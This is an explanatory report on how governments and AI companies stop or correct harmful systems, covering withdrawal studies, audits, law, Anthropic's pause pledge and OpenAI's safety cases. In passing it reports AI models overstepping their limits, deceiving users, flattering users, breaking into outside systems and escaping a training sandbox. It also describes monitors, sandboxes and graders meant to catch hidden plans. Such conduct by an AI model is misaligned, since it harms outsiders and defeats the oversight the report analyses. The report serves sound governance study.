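Critical reporting contributed to 39 percent of the withdrawals that Redden and colleagues found, but this does not show that it makes withdrawal more likely. Suppose governments use 1,000 systems and withdraw 100, of which 40 had bad press. If 360 of the 900 remaining systems also had bad press, governments withdrew 40 of 400 criticised systems and 60 of 600 others. Both rates are 10 percent, so bad press made no difference. If only 45 of the remaining systems had bad press, governments withdrew 40 of 85 criticised systems, or 47 percent, compared with 7 percent of the others. A researcher who looks only at the 100 withdrawn systems would find that 40 percent had bad press in both situations.

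In Chappidi and Singh's survey, respondents described five systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had not. Three of the five had technical problems during development, so such problems evidently don't always stop a project.

Johnson and colleagues included 16 surviving algorithms, which makes their comparisons more useful. But every algorithm in their sample had faced calls to abandon it, and they favoured well-documented cases, so they can't tell how algorithms fare when nobody campaigns against them. A sounder study would list systems when agencies introduce them and follow them all. Redden and colleagues want governments to publish registers of their systems, which would make such a study possible. Until someone does that study, the case for any arrangement has to rest on how it works and what happened where people tried it.

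### Tracking harm

An organisation can assign one office to collect evidence of harm from all its parts. This leads to correction only if the office looks for harm instead of waiting for complaints, and if someone who reads its figures has the power to stop the practice. The tracking cell in Afghanistan depended on what military units sent it, and only commanders could act on its records.

The invented city with the heating subsidy could have used such a unit. At least 24 percent of its letters were wrong, since 2,400 of the 10,000 households won their appeals. Suppose a clerk checks 20 random letters before the first mailing, and the city has agreed to stop if three or more are wrong. With an error rate of 24 percent, the chance of stopping is 89 percent. If only 2 percent of the letters were wrong, the chance of stopping by mistake would be under 1 percent. The city should set the threshold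 beforehand, because once three wrong letters turn up, the fraud team will argue that three is too few to justify stopping.

The check works because the clerk picks the letters at random and finds out what each household really earned. A clerk who only compared the letters with the tax records would repeat the software's mistake. A unit that does such checks finds only the kinds of harm that someone has defined, as with Ofqual's count of anomalous grades. It also needs protection, which the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists lacked, from superiors who dislike its findings.

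### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few people first and expands only if nothing goes badly wrong. It keeps the previous version so that it can go back, which is why the GPT-4o rollback took only about a day. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use in July had failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned these failures into new tests.

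A small trial can miss rare harm. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has a 90 percent chance of including no cases, and if a case occurs, someone still has to notice it. Harm that builds up over months, or that falls on people other than the users, is even harder to detect. A trial also fails if managers watch the wrong thing. The Australian government piloted Robodebt, and OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it.

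A system is harder to abandon when other work depends on it. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a stand-alone chatbot much more easily than an algorithm built into a bureaucratic process. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much care people could receive, officials scrambled to create a new process and train human assessors. The researchers advise owners to plan and budget from the start for working without the algorithm, which keeps down what Collingridge called the control cost.

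### Gates before release

A release gate is a test that a system must pass before its developer may release it or continue training it. AI companies have written such gates into their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of these policies. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

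A pre-release safety review can stop only the harms it tests for. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. The framework gave priority to risks that were severe, new, measurable and either instantaneous or irremediable. Its main categories were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The risk that a chatbot gradually worsens people's judgement does not fit those criteria well, and no other test in the release process measured sycophancy.

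OpenAI has since required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that such a review can stop a commercial product. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model overstepped its limits, and it deceived users more than its predecessor did. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and planned to train the same base model further, so it gave up relatively little by holding this version back. It is less clear what the company would do if a model failed the review and it had nothing else to sell. OpenAI also sets the standard and decides whether the model has met it.

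### Investigators, auditors and courts

Independent investigators can ask questions that the people in charge would rather avoid. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt uncovered documents that helped recipients win a larger settlement, but it reported more than three years after income averaging had ended. A review can do more good when it happens earlier. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outsiders to evaluate PRECOBS, a crime-prediction system, while they were still testing it. Redden and colleagues report that the review informed the decision not to adopt it.

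Critical government reviews contributed to only 12 of the 61 cancellations, nearly always alongside critical press coverage. For example, Canada's privacy authorities began to investigate Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, after media reports about it. The company then agreed to leave the Canadian market. Investigators who act only after journalists do will miss the practices that journalists never hear about, so Redden and colleagues want regulators to have enough money to start their own inquiries.

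Auditors test a system directly, often by giving it many cases and comparing the results. Johnson and colleagues found large audits highly effective. One audit, Gender Shades, measured how the accuracy of commercial facial recognition varied with race and gender, and many organisations cited it when they later stopped selling or using the technology.

The main obstacle is lack of access to the algorithms. In Missouri, critics of a planned algorithm for allocating home care could not run it themselves, so legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to fill out assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate its effects. Jordan's government has refused to reveal which signs of poverty its cash assistance algorithm uses, and it was still using the algorithm when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

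An audit can also lead a developer to repair a system instead of withdrawing it. After outside researchers found flaws in a model that several hundred American hospitals used to predict sepsis, its maker, Epic, rebuilt it with different data. Repair may be the right outcome for a medical tool, but it does not satisfy people who object to a system's purpose. For example, police can do more harm with a surveillance tool that works better.

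If an owner refuses to stop, a court or regulator may order it to. Johnson and colleagues found that forcing an owner to stop took significantly longer than a voluntary decision, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home care spent more than 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice before they reached a settlement. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others got no compensation.

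Johnson and colleagues think legislatures can act faster by banning a type of system outright. Nine of the 19 legal actions that Redden and colleagues counted were city bans of this sort, but campaigners had worked for years to get them. A ban therefore looks quick only if a researcher counts from the bill rather than from the first complaint.

Orders and bans also leave the vendor free to sell elsewhere. PredPol, which made crime-prediction software, still had contracts with dozens of American police forces after some cities dropped it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company changed its name.

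### Reporting duties and the law in December 2026

Incident reporting rules require an organisation to tell an outside body about harm within a fixed time. Others can then protect themselves, and a regulator can look for patterns that no single company would see. Such a rule might have warned the operators of the Australian Medicare portal earlier. But a deadline that starts at discovery has no effect on a company that has not looked for harm. Anthropic's models got into outside systems from April, and such a deadline would not have started until the company read its records in July.

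The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on correction. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide on welfare benefits. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. Providers must also monitor these systems after release and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. National authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system.

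Companies don't have to follow the high-risk rules yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An automated welfare check like Robodebt could therefore run in Europe for another year before these duties applied to it. Data-protection and human-rights law already apply, and a Dutch court used human-rights law in 2020 to stop SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud.

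The Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models are further along. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to track and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that developers restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine those that refuse.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident it lists involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty under this law to report it. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but takes effect only on 1 January 2027,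 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

These laws are also poorly suited to what happened in 2026, because most of the trouble came from models that companies were still testing or training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers models the company has released to outsiders. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. It is uncertain how fully such rules would apply to the experimental model behind most of the July attack.

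In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until it does.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also promise in advance to stop. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

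Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company had added the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

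Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest safeguard levels alone. It cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. In February its models did not yet meet the conditions for outside review. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over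 competitors.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training. Futurism called the argument about competition a spurious excuse for giving up a central promise, since Anthropic could still lead by example and political climates change. The site also found the timing suspicious, because Pete Hegseth had threatened Anthropic's military contract on the day the company announced the decision. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic gave in to the threat, since it refused the Pentagon's terms later that week.

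*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, argues that the policy had always let the company revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and that readers had mistaken it for a firmer promise. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it means the pledge had offered less protection than many people thought.

A company has a commercial reason to keep a promise to pause only while pausing costs less than breaking the promise. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a company $1 billion, and breaking its promise would cost it $300 million in lost customers and staff. The company would then save money by breaking the promise. An $800 million fine for breaking it would make pausing cheaper. So would a rule that made its rivals pause too, if this cut the cost of pausing to $200 million. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety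 restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similarly suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 the company activated safeguards that included them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic could afford those safeguards. The promise was never tested by a long and expensive pause, because the company removed it first. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had revised the new version three times, a sign of how easily a company can change rules it writes for itself.

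Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 without a pledge of this kind, so a binding promise is not necessary for a pause. But they paused only after agents had broken into other people's systems, whereas the original pledge was supposed to make Anthropic stop before anyone came to harm.

### Safety cases before further training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as an established tool in safety-critical industries and says AI researchers are now debating them. In a case for a training run, the main claim might be that agents can't harm anyone outside the company. The developer would support it with narrower claims, such as that the sandbox has no route to the internet and that a monitor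 will catch any escape. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out of the sandbox.

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents had reached the internet during training, OpenAI called for documentation of this kind before any developer continues reinforcement learning on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

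1. The training team explains how it will discourage cheating, contain the agents and monitor them.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
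5. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan to pause all the training it affects.
6. After a serious incident, investigators look for the cause with experiments on the training process. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and later publishes the findings.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* recommends that developers record what agents do in storage that nobody can alter. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and stop if it does so too often. The automatic graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide its plans.

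The fifth step might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had kept OpenAI from resuming its tests so soon after the repair in early July. The automatic pause would have helped less, because staff did respond to the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the July attack happened during tests, so it is unclear whether they would have applied.

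The dissenting report is a valuable safeguard because it makes finding faults somebody's job. However, its author and the leaders with vetoes may all depend on evidence from the training team. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, all three will miss it one time in eight when they work independently, but half the time when they rely on the same evidence and so succeed or fail together. The leaders with vetoes also work for the company that wants the model, though OpenAI plans to open its safety cases to auditors and to make the leaders of a training run directly responsible for those cases.

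OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. TheZvi, a frequent critic of the AI companies, was unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if carried out in full. By 18 November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

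### Thresholds for every company

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for the proposal. At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor what its model does.

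OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity is easy to calculate and less open to dispute than a judgement of whether a model is dangerous, so it might reduce the ambiguity that Anthropic complained of.

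The perplexity threshold also has serious faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values. He also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could make a model much more capable without approaching the threshold. OpenAI has published its own models' values, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can check them.

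OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of development a few hours earlier. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident. TheZvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Unless a law supports the body's standards, a member that ignores them will risk little more than its reputation.
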